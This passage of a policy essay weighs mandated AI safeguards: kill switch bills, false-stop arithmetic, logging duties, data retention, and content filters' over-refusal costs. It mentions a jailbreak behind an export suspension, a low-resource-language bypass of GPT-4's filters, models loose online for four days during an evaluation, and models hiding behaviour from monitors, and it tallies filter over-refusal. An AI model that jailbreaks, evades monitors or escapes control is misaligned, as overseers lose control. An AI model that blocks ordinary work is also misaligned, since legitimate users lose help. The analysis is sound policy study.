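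Ted Lieu's office says the AI Kill Switch Act addresses the problems behind both this episode and the Hugging Face break-in. That is doubtful here too, because on Anthropic's account nobody had used the jailbreak to cause harm, and a jailbroken model is doing what its user asks. The Secretary would have to argue that Anthropic did not intend the user's goal. If that argument succeeded, the bill would require a proportionate response and a report to Congress, which the export order did not. But the bill leaves the Commerce Department's export powers as they are, so a future government could still choose a blunter export order instead.

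### False stops and missed emergencies

Whether the June order was a false activation depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. In general, a rule that makes it easier to stop a system will prevent more disasters but also cause more needless outages. An example with invented numbers shows how many needless outages there can be for each disaster prevented.

Suppose a company has two detectors that check for signs that its model is out of control. Each misses 10% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm in 2% of years. The company could stop the model when either detector goes off, or only when both do.

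| Rule | Real emergencies missed | Years with a false stop |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either detector can trigger a stop | 1% | about 4% |
| Both detectors must agree | 19% | 0.04% |

If either can trigger a stop, the company misses an emergency only when both detectors fail, which happens 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. The chance that a year passes without a false alarm from either is 98% × 98%, or about 96%, so about 4% of years contain a false stop. If both must agree, the system catches an emergency only when both detectors work, which is 90% × 90% = 81% of the time, so it misses 19%. Both raise a false alarm in 2% × 2% = 0.04% of years. (Even that is too high if the two alarms have to sound at the same moment.)

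These figures assume that the detectors fail independently. Real detectors often use the same logs or similar models, and an AI system hiding its behaviour may fool both. If they always failed together, the second detector would not help, and either rule would miss 10% of emergencies and cause false stops in 2% of years.

The better rule depends on how often emergencies happen and how much worse it is to miss one than to stop for nothing. Suppose the chance of a real emergency is 2% in any year. Letting either detector act alone then misses 0.36 fewer emergencies per 100 years than requiring both to agree, but causes about 3.9 more false stops. It is the better rule if a missed emergency does more than about 11 times the harm of a false stop. If emergencies are ten times rarer, that threshold rises to about 109 times. The more likely people think an AI catastrophe is, the more readily they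 will accept outages from false stops.

The same arithmetic roughly applies to the people who can order a stop. A developer can already stop its own model, and the AI Kill Switch Act would also let the Secretary order a stop, so either could act alone. That should reduce missed emergencies and increase false stops. Requiring a second official's consent would have the opposite effect. California's plan falls somewhere between the two, because the state would step in only after the company had refused to act.

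Graduated responses can make the choice less stark. One alarm might be enough to suspend an account or slow the model for an hour, while a full shutdown would need two. A false alarm would then do much less harm, although a fast-moving emergency could do more damage while the company waited for the second alarm.

### The case for and against a mandate

When Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, they said that no rule required developers of the most powerful models to keep a working way to intervene. They cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported such a requirement. Most developers can probably stop their models today, but they might lose that ability as customers demand systems that never go down, or hesitate to use it because every hour offline costs them money. A legal duty would make both less likely.

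Supporters also argue that control helps the industry. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expects developers who can shut down their agents to win customers in riskier markets. Supporters can also point to June 2026, when the government showed that it will shut down a model if it is worried enough. The tool it used could not distinguish an American hospital from a foreign spy. A law written for the purpose could at least offer smaller steps and require a record of the reasons.

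Critics see the same episode as a warning against giving officials more power of this kind. The CyberScoop piece argues that foreign governments will not want to run American agents if Washington can order them shut off, and that Europe is already developing alternatives. The June order has probably done some of that damage without any kill switch law. The piece also argues that revenue and computing costs are poor measures of danger, and that CISA would have too much discretion. It proposes compulsory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead.

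Other critics doubt that the switch would matter. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Bill Gates thinks AI systems cannot yet seize computers and make themselves impossible to shut down, so lawmakers should require monitoring instead. DW notes that even under the law, the government would depend on profit-driven companies to cooperate. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that the proposals leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies fairly well who decides, but it is much looser about when a shutdown is justified.

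Gates's objection has some merit in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI was running the evaluation, so it very likely had the means to stop its models throughout the four days they spent on the internet. A law requiring a kill switch would not have shortened that time unless someone had noticed sooner what the models were doing.

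## When does compulsory monitoring of AI use create new dangers?

Companies usually need monitoring to notice a runaway AI system in time. But monitoring can mean keeping or analysing what users type, and some users tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else.

### What companies must record

The European Union's AI Act has some of the broadest logging rules, covering "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to automatically record events that help people spot risks and check how the system is working. The Act leaves most of the log's contents open, but it is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each search, the database searched, any input that produced a match, and who checked the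 result.

The system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, unless another law, especially one on data protection, provides otherwise. An employer that runs recruitment software on its own computers would therefore hold the logs about its applicants.

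These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

An ordinary chatbot is not usually high-risk, so the Act does not require its developer to log every conversation. But the 2026 amendment lets the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, order a company to keep any data the office considers necessary to check compliance. This power covers most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include the best-known chatbots. The clause sets no maximum retention period, but the office may use the data it collects only for the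 purposes of the Act.

Incident reports contain much less about ordinary users. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, under a clause quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That part of the Act has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty. The Commission's draft form for them, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer realised it had to report the incident. A regulator could calculate from those dates how long the company took to act.

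Since November 2025, New York State has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Operators can hardly do this without analysing users' conversations.

Age checks collect a different kind of data. A check may use an identity document, a face scan or bank records, and a specialist firm often carries it out, so the data may end up with a company the user has never heard of. Britain has required strong age checks for online pornography since July 2025. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that a California law enacted in September 2026 requires chatbot operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors. A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 requires several methods of checking age, including at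 least one that does not need government ID. The New York law also requires companies to delete the age data afterwards, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

### What monitoring has caught and missed

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code. Over the next ten days it traced a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company banned the accounts and notified targeted organisations. Anthropic could not have reconstructed the campaign without records of what the hackers had asked the model to do.

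Records can also help people hold a company accountable. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August and based much of their case on his chats with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

Sometimes a company detects a danger but misjudges it. In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and considered telling the Canadian police, but decided that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. That month the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A lower threshold might have saved them, though nobody knows what the police would have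 done. But OpenAI would then also have reported many people who never meant any harm.

These companies were already monitoring their services, so the three cases are better evidence for monitoring than for a mandate. A mandate would help where companies would otherwise not monitor their services, or would delete records that might embarrass them. It can also create a risk when it requires companies to monitor the model itself, because training a model against its monitor can teach the model to hide what it is doing.

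### Records attract thieves and lawyers

The longer a company keeps its records, the more it can lose in a single break-in. A service with ten million conversations a day would store about 300 million if it deleted each one after 30 days, and about 1.8 billion if it kept them for six months.

OpenAI had to extend its storage in this way in 2025 because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. In May, federal magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate amount of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

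OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order in The New York Times' lawsuit required it to keep them. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, but the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) left OpenAI holding the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

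There is no public evidence that anyone stole the preserved chats, which OpenAI said it kept in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. The order is only partly comparable to a safety law, because it was meant to preserve evidence for one case and stopped adding chats after about four and a half months, whereas a retention law normally has no end date. Still, it shows that a court or regulator can override a company's promise to delete data.

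Once records exist, other people can demand them. In January 2026 a judge upheld orders for OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI in March to produce another 88 million. OpenAI already kept tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, so the publishers could have demanded many logs even without the preservation order. By Wiener's test, a retention mandate is responsible only for the records it adds.

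Identity documents have already leaked. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had compromised 5CA, a customer support contractor, and was demanding a ransom. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the breach may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos. SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the hackers claimed to have more than two million such photos.

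5CA had used the photos to review appeals about age, so some of the people affected were probably adults who had sent their ID because Discord had wrongly judged them too young. An age check that makes more mistakes will lead to more appeals, and so to more stored documents, even if the check itself needs no ID. It is unclear how many of these appeals resulted from a law, since Discord also had its own minimum age.

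A firm that checks documents for many businesses is a bigger target for hackers. In September 2026 the identity-checking company IDScan confirmed a breach after a dark-web marketplace offered more than 153 million scans of driver's licences (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans*). Its breach filing listed 13 million affected people (Gonzales, 2026, *IDScan Breach Filing*). IDScan's customers include banks, gun shops and cannabis retailers, so this was not a leak from chatbot age checks. But if many chatbot companies hired the same verification firm and it kept the documents, it would hold a similar store.

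### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor will be wrong most of the time if it is looking for something rare enough. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that a flagged conversation is really dangerous is:

(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

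That is about 1 in 100. The monitor is rarely wrong about a conversation, but there are so many harmless conversations that false alarms far outnumber the real cases.

Now suppose that people review every flag. They recognise 90% of the dangerous conversations they see, and wrongly pass on 5% of the harmless ones. For ten million conversations, the results would be:

| Stage | Dangerous conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that are dangerous |
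|---|---|---|---|
| Everything users write | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the monitor | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| After human review | 89 | about 500 | 15% |

Review cuts false alarms from about 10,000 to 500, which might be few enough for a specialist team to investigate. But it also raises the number of missed dangerous conversations from 1 to 11. Requiring two detectors to agree before a shutdown involves the same trade-off.

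Review also takes time and intrudes on privacy. At five minutes a flag, the reviewers would need about 840 hours, and they would read about 10,000 harmless private conversations to find 99 dangerous ones. A second AI model would review the flags faster and might spare people's privacy, but it could make the same mistakes as the first.

The 90% figure also assumes that reviewers stay alert when 99 out of 100 flags are false. Hospitals have found this difficult and call the problem alarm fatigue. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from patient monitors at 77 intensive care beds. Of the 12,671 heart rhythm alarms they examined, about 89% were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that the more alarms a nurse had recently heard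 that needed no action, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study could not prove that these alarms caused the delay, but alarm fatigue would produce the same pattern.

Reviewing chats is different work from nursing, and nobody has measured how much reviewers' attention slips. If reviewers recognised 60% of the dangerous conversations they saw instead of 90%, they would pass on only 59 of the original 100.

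Compulsory reporting can move the overload from a company to the police. American law requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to a national clearinghouse. A company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so it has reason to report anything doubtful. The clearinghouse received about 36 million reports in 2023. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that police were overwhelmed and struggled to tell which reports were urgent, partly because many contained too little information. The reports have still led to children being rescued, so the better remedy may be fewer, more detailed reports. Fines for failing to report AI incidents could create the same incentive to report too much.

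A false alarm can also do lasting damage to the person flagged. In 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google would not restore the account.

A monitor's flags are much more likely to be right when what it looks for is less rare. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If a monitor with the same invented error rates judged each user once a week, about 60% of its flags would be right. Mistakes would also matter less, because showing a crisis line's number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm. New York's duty to look for suicidal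 thoughts is therefore easier to defend than a duty to report possible attackers to the police would be.

### People who know they are watched

Some people avoid lawful activities because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic to them fell sharply after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed how much the US government was monitoring the internet. Reading an encyclopedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, and most readers presumably had ordinary reasons.

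Fear of the government may not be the only cause. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017) compared Google searches in the United States and 40 of its trading partners before and after the leaks. Searches fell most for terms that people had rated as both personally embarrassing and sensitive because they might interest the government. Both studies compare behaviour before and after a single event, so another change at the same time could explain part of the fall.

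There is more direct evidence that compulsory reporting can keep people from seeking help. Many American states require certain professionals to report some kinds of abuse to the authorities. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) surveyed more than 2,000 people who had contacted a domestic violence hotline. Over a third had at some point avoided asking someone for help because they feared that person would have to report the abuse. Most of those whose cases had led to a report said the report made things worse. The survey could not reach people who had been too afraid to contact the hotline, and it did not measure how many others the reports had protected.

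Nobody has shown an effect of this size among chatbot users. Many people confide in chatbots even though the companies store what they write, and OpenAI's 0.15% amounted to more than a million people a week. But they may become more careful if they think a chat could lead to a police visit. In August 2025 OpenAI said it might report threats against other people to the police, but was not reporting self-harm, to respect users' privacy. In September it said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, it would try to contact their parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. This could save a child whose parents did not know anything was wrong, but it also gives children who are afraid of their parents a reason not to confide in the chatbot.

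Monitoring is meant to deter some people, such as those seeking help to plan an attack. But an attacker can switch to a model that runs on a private computer, where no company sees the conversation. A determined attacker is more likely to do this than someone in distress, who may stop asking for help instead.

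## When do compulsory content filters do harm?

Some people stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear somebody is reading, and a content filter can deter them even if nobody is. Developers chose to install most of the filters on today's leading AI models, so most evidence about filters' mistakes comes from voluntary ones, but laws have begun to require filters too.

### How a score becomes a refusal

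A filter contains a model called a classifier, trained on examples of harmful and harmless text. The classifier scores each request or answer, say from 0 to 1, for how likely it is to be harmful. If the score is above the operator's threshold, the system may refuse, show a warning or a crisis line's number, or hand the request to a weaker model that could do less damage.

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. With invented but realistic-looking numbers, three thresholds might work out like this:

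| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 20,000 |

Lowering the filter's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks about 48 harmless ones for each of those 20. Lowering it again to 0.1 stops only eight more and blocks nearly 2,400 harmless requests for each. Blatantly harmful requests score high, so a high threshold catches them, but the remaining ones look much like ordinary work.

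The right threshold for blocking a request depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request, and B the loss from blocking a harmless one. Blocking is better when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, that is, when p is greater than B ÷ (B + H). If answering a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. At that threshold, 99 in 100 of the requests that are only just blocked are harmless. A filter may therefore have the right threshold even if most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

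A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. An operator can also change which subjects the filter covers, and this often matters more than the threshold.

### What Anthropic's filters have cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on its filters. Its public model, Fable, and its restricted model, Mythos, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model answers instead.

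The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out in November 2026. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. Fable still blocks most biology research, as well as penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weak points.

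Fable 5.1 had already brought a similar cut in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. Part of that cut came from a policy change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs to exploit them. If both cuts applied to the same mix of work, about 16% of the original interventions would remain.

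The biology filter was the least selective. When Fable 5 launched in June, it blocked almost all biology queries. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a new classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic says this classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. If so, most of the questions blocked earlier were ones that Anthropic now considers safe to answer, such as what a lab result means.

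At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this includes justified blocks, so the share of sessions with a false alarm was lower still. But the average covers many people who never ask about biology or security, and tests on technical subjects gave much worse results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards affected the result. The drop is so large that the test probably counted blocked questions as wrong, whereas an ordinary user would usually have got an answer from Opus.

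Comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1 gives a better idea of what users lose after a fallback, because the two differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a demanding coding test, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, with Opus completing the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's filter caught. This loss is much smaller than an outright refusal would cause.

Most of these measurements are the company's own, and a percentage cut does not show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* predicted that the company would reduce false alarms without abandoning its aggressive approach, which the company has done so far.

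### How much a better classifier can help

Anthropic's researchers have also measured a narrower kind of filter, which covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The first stage checks every exchange and takes very little compute, because it reuses calculations the main model has already made. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which is more accurate but takes more compute. The first stage never refuses a request itself, so it can be oversensitive without annoying users.

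In a trial, this system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and needed a fortieth of the computing power of the baseline, a single large classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a method that extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions.

An earlier version of the filter, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. It also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The later version caused fewer refusals, needed less computation and was harder to beat. Changing the filter's threshold alone could not have produced all three improvements.

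On a service with ten million exchanges a day, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 5,000 flags a day. The low rate also depends on the filter's narrow subject. A filter that has to catch most hacking and most biology will flag far more ordinary work, however good the classifier is.

Over-refusal was cruder a few years ago. A 2023 test called XSTest included safe questions that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a running computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them.

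### Who bears the mistakes

These filters often block people who defend computer systems, because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July after its export-control suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had led to the suspension. This is the closest any government has come to forcing a filter on a leading model. If the technique was just a request to fix flawed code, as Anthropic maintained, a filter that reliably blocks it is likely to block some defenders too.

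Vetted defenders can avoid the problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. This helps a bank's security team more than a volunteer who maintains free software. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access.

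Patients and doctors also lost access to Fable 5's answers while it blocked nearly all biology questions. They usually got an answer from a capable older model instead, and nobody has documented an injury. In research, good and bad uses are harder to separate. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would also block research that could lead to similar drugs.

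Users sometimes pay for requests that a filter wrongly blocks. As of September, Anthropic charged for some requests that its biology classifier stopped before the model wrote anything, to make coordinated attacks on the filter more expensive. The company said false alarms were rarest in the categories it charged for.

Filters can both miss harmful content and block harmless content in languages with little training data. In a 2023 experiment, translating harmful requests into such languages got them past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. Filters can also be harsher in one language than another. A review commissioned by Meta found that during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, the company removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew, partly because it had a classifier for hostile speech only in Arabic.

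### The "alignment backfire" experiments

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) ran 1,584 simulations to test whether a safety measure that works in English could do harm in another language. In each, ten AI agents with invented personalities talked for 15 turns as residents of a closed facility, where events gradually introduced sexual pressure, punishment and exclusion. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, gave none, some or all of the agents a short prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests and protect vulnerable people.

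A computer then scored each group by searching its conversation for keywords and markers. Sexual content and private asides (text representing an agent's unspoken thoughts) raised the score, while protective language lowered it. Fukui calls this score an index of "collective pathology".

In English, giving the prompt to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.84 standard deviations. In Japanese, it raised the index by 0.77, an effect Fukui calls "alignment backfire". About 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, compared with 41% in English, where agents more often stood up for a particular person. Fukui suggests that the agents in Japanese sounded caring without challenging anyone.

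The next set of simulations covered 16 languages. In the first stage, the index fell in eight languages and rose in the other eight, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French. In the full data, however, the combined rise in those last eight languages was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The two groups of languages differed mainly in how many private asides the agents produced, and writing down more private thoughts is not obviously worse behavior. The prompt's effect on sexual content did not differ significantly between the groups.

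The Japanese result also came from only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. In two others, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, the prompt slightly lowered the index in Japanese, though not significantly. The prompt was always in English, which may have made it harder for the Japanese agents to follow. No native speakers reviewed the translations.

Above all, Fukui tested a prompt rather than a filter, on agents acting out an extreme scene with no human users. The experiments are a good reason to test a safeguard in every language people will use it in, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a filter harms people in Tokyo.

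### Crisis protocols and online safety duties

California's companion chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, covers chatbots that people use for something like a relationship. As enacted, it bars operators from offering these chatbots without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

Ending a conversation about suicide is riskier than making an unnecessary referral. An operator worried about lawsuits may block any mention of suicide, and so turn away a person who wanted to talk or a parent worried about a child. A 2014 review of 13 studies found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who had been asked about suicide, though clinicians once feared that asking might plant the idea. Talking to a chatbot is different, however, and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges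 that a chatbot made things much worse by continuing to talk.

How the operator makes the referral matters too. In a 2019 randomised trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, some users received a short exchange that addressed their reasons for not contacting a crisis service. They were 23% more likely to report using one than users who got the ordinary referral. The outcome was self-reported, but it suggests that a referral can do more good if it offers more than a phone number.

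Nobody yet knows whether the California law has reduced suicides. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure will not show how many of the referred users were in danger, how many called, or how many gave up on the chatbot after a refusal.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is much broader. It requires social media and search services to protect users from illegal content, and to protect children from material such as pornography and the encouragement of suicide. As passed, it covers only some chatbots, such as those that let users share the model's output with other users. Companies generally comply by using a mix of classifiers, human moderators and age checks.

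The children's duties in the UK's Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Within about a week, BBC Verify found that X and Reddit had restricted posts about the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and a parliamentary debate on grooming gangs, for users who had not proved their age. The Act did not require companies to hide such posts from adults. These examples show that overblocking happened, but they don't establish how common it was.

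Some evidence suggests the checks helped. The regulator, Ofcom, reported that visits to pornography sites from Britain fell by nearly a third in the following three months. Part of the drop came from people disguising their location, since use of software for doing so more than doubled at first. The figure also combines adults and children, so it doesn't show how many children the checks protected.

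### Why one-sided penalties lead to overblocking

Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act also requires companies to have "particular regard" to free expression and to let users complain about removed posts. But it is far easier to show that a company left a dangerous post up than to show that it thought too little about free expression before removing a harmless one. California's law is more lopsided, because it lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation but gives no claim to people whom a chatbot wrongly refused.

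Fines for missed harms can lead a company to block too many requests. Suppose that wrongly blocking a request causes the user a loss of 1, and answering a harmful one causes its victims a loss of 99. Counting everyone's losses, by the threshold formula, the company should block requests with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. But the company may lose only 0.1 when it annoys a customer. If a fine makes it bear the full 99 for each missed harm, its own best threshold for blocking is about 0.1%, and it will block many requests that it ought to answer.

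Without any law, the same company might bear only a hundredth of the victims' loss. It would then answer any request with less than about a 9% chance of being harmful, which is far too lax. So a law can be right to penalize missed harm and still make the company too cautious.

FOSTA, a 2018 American law, led to a clear case of overblocking. It made websites liable for knowingly facilitating sex trafficking and made it a crime to run a site to promote prostitution. Within days of Congress passing it, Craigslist closed its entire personal ads section, saying it could not take the risk. By early 2021, federal prosecutors had used the new criminal provision once.

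Germany's 2017 network enforcement law threatened social media companies with fines of up to €50 million if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts. In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed only about 27% of the items that users reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. The companies therefore did not delete every reported item just to be safe, but these figures don't measure how many of the deletions were mistakes.

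Competition also restrains overblocking. Anthropic loosened Fable's filters three times in about five months, and says it did so partly in response to customers. A mandate weakens this pressure if it makes every competitor equally cautious, because frustrated customers then can't switch to a less restrictive one.

### When many refusals are worth it

The best defence of a strict filter is that wrongly blocking a request can do far less harm than wrongly allowing one. A blocked student loses a few minutes or gets a slightly worse answer, while a successful biological attack could kill millions of people. Anthropic gave this reason for launching Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, and added that the alternative was to keep the model from everyone for weeks or months.

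As a rough example, if a filter blocks a billion harmless questions and each refusal costs the user a dollar's worth of inconvenience, the total loss is $1 billion. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the filter makes up for that loss by lowering the chance of that disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

A content filter is useful only if it lowers the chance of harm. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges filters on hosted models to be modestly effective and notes that sophisticated users can turn to open models, which anyone can run without the filter. A filter therefore does the most good while the hosted model can do something dangerous that open models cannot. Once an open model catches up, the filter may still stop careless or unskilled attackers, but it provides less protection and burdens legitimate users just as much.

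The argument is also much weaker for lesser harms. The danger of bioweapons does not justify a law that covers insults or sexual language. In biology, the dollar figure is sometimes far too low, because a few of the blocked requests may come from people working on a vaccine or treatment, and delaying their work could also lead to deaths.

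## How can one tell whether a mandated safeguard does more good than harm?

A safeguard helps a person when it removes more risk than it adds, that is, when r × e is greater than s, where r is the person's risk without the safeguard, e is the fraction of that risk it removes, and s is the risk it adds. For example, a safeguard that halves a danger and adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 helps anyone whose original risk was above 2 in 100,000 and harms anyone whose risk was below that. The same test applies when weighing a filter's needless refusals against the disaster it might prevent.

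Because r and s differ between people, a mandate can help on average and still harm a whole group. Suppose a safeguard removes half of a fatal risk in a population of a million (all these numbers are invented):

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths a year without the safeguard | 180 | 2 | 182 |
| Deaths it prevents | 90 | 1 | 91 |
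| Deaths it causes | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Net lives saved | 81 | −3 | 78 |

Overall, the safeguard saves seven people for each one it kills, but in Group B it kills four for each one it saves. Exempting Group B would raise the net number of lives saved from 78 to 81, if someone could identify its members in advance. Children sitting in front of early airbags were in Group B mainly because s was high for them. American children who received oral polio vaccine in the 1990s were in it because r had fallen almost to zero.

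### Adding up a shutdown capability

A shutdown capability can do several kinds of good and harm, and an assessment has to weight each by how much it matters. It should count only the changes that the mandate causes, since most developers can already stop their models.

Suppose a real emergency has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $50 billion, and a mandate raises the chance of stopping it in time from 60% to 80%. That adds a 0.2% chance each year of avoiding the loss. With invented figures for the other outcomes, the sum looks like this:

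| Outcome | Added chance per year | Cost or saving each time | Average effect per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a real emergency | 0.2% | $50 billion saved | $100 million gain |
| False activation | 4% | $500 million lost | $20 million loss |
| Hijack by an attacker | 0.1% | $10 billion lost | $10 million loss |

The mandate has a net benefit of $70 million a year, before the cost of running it. But if hospitals and banks came to depend on the model and a false stop cost $3 billion, the mandate would lose $30 million a year. A law that is worth having now could therefore become harmful in a few years, unless real emergencies became more costly too.

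With the original figures, the mandate does as much harm as good if it adds a 0.8% chance of a hijack each year. Nobody knows whether the true figure would be above or below that. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the decision may depend more on security than on the cost of an ordinary outage.

### Comparing risks

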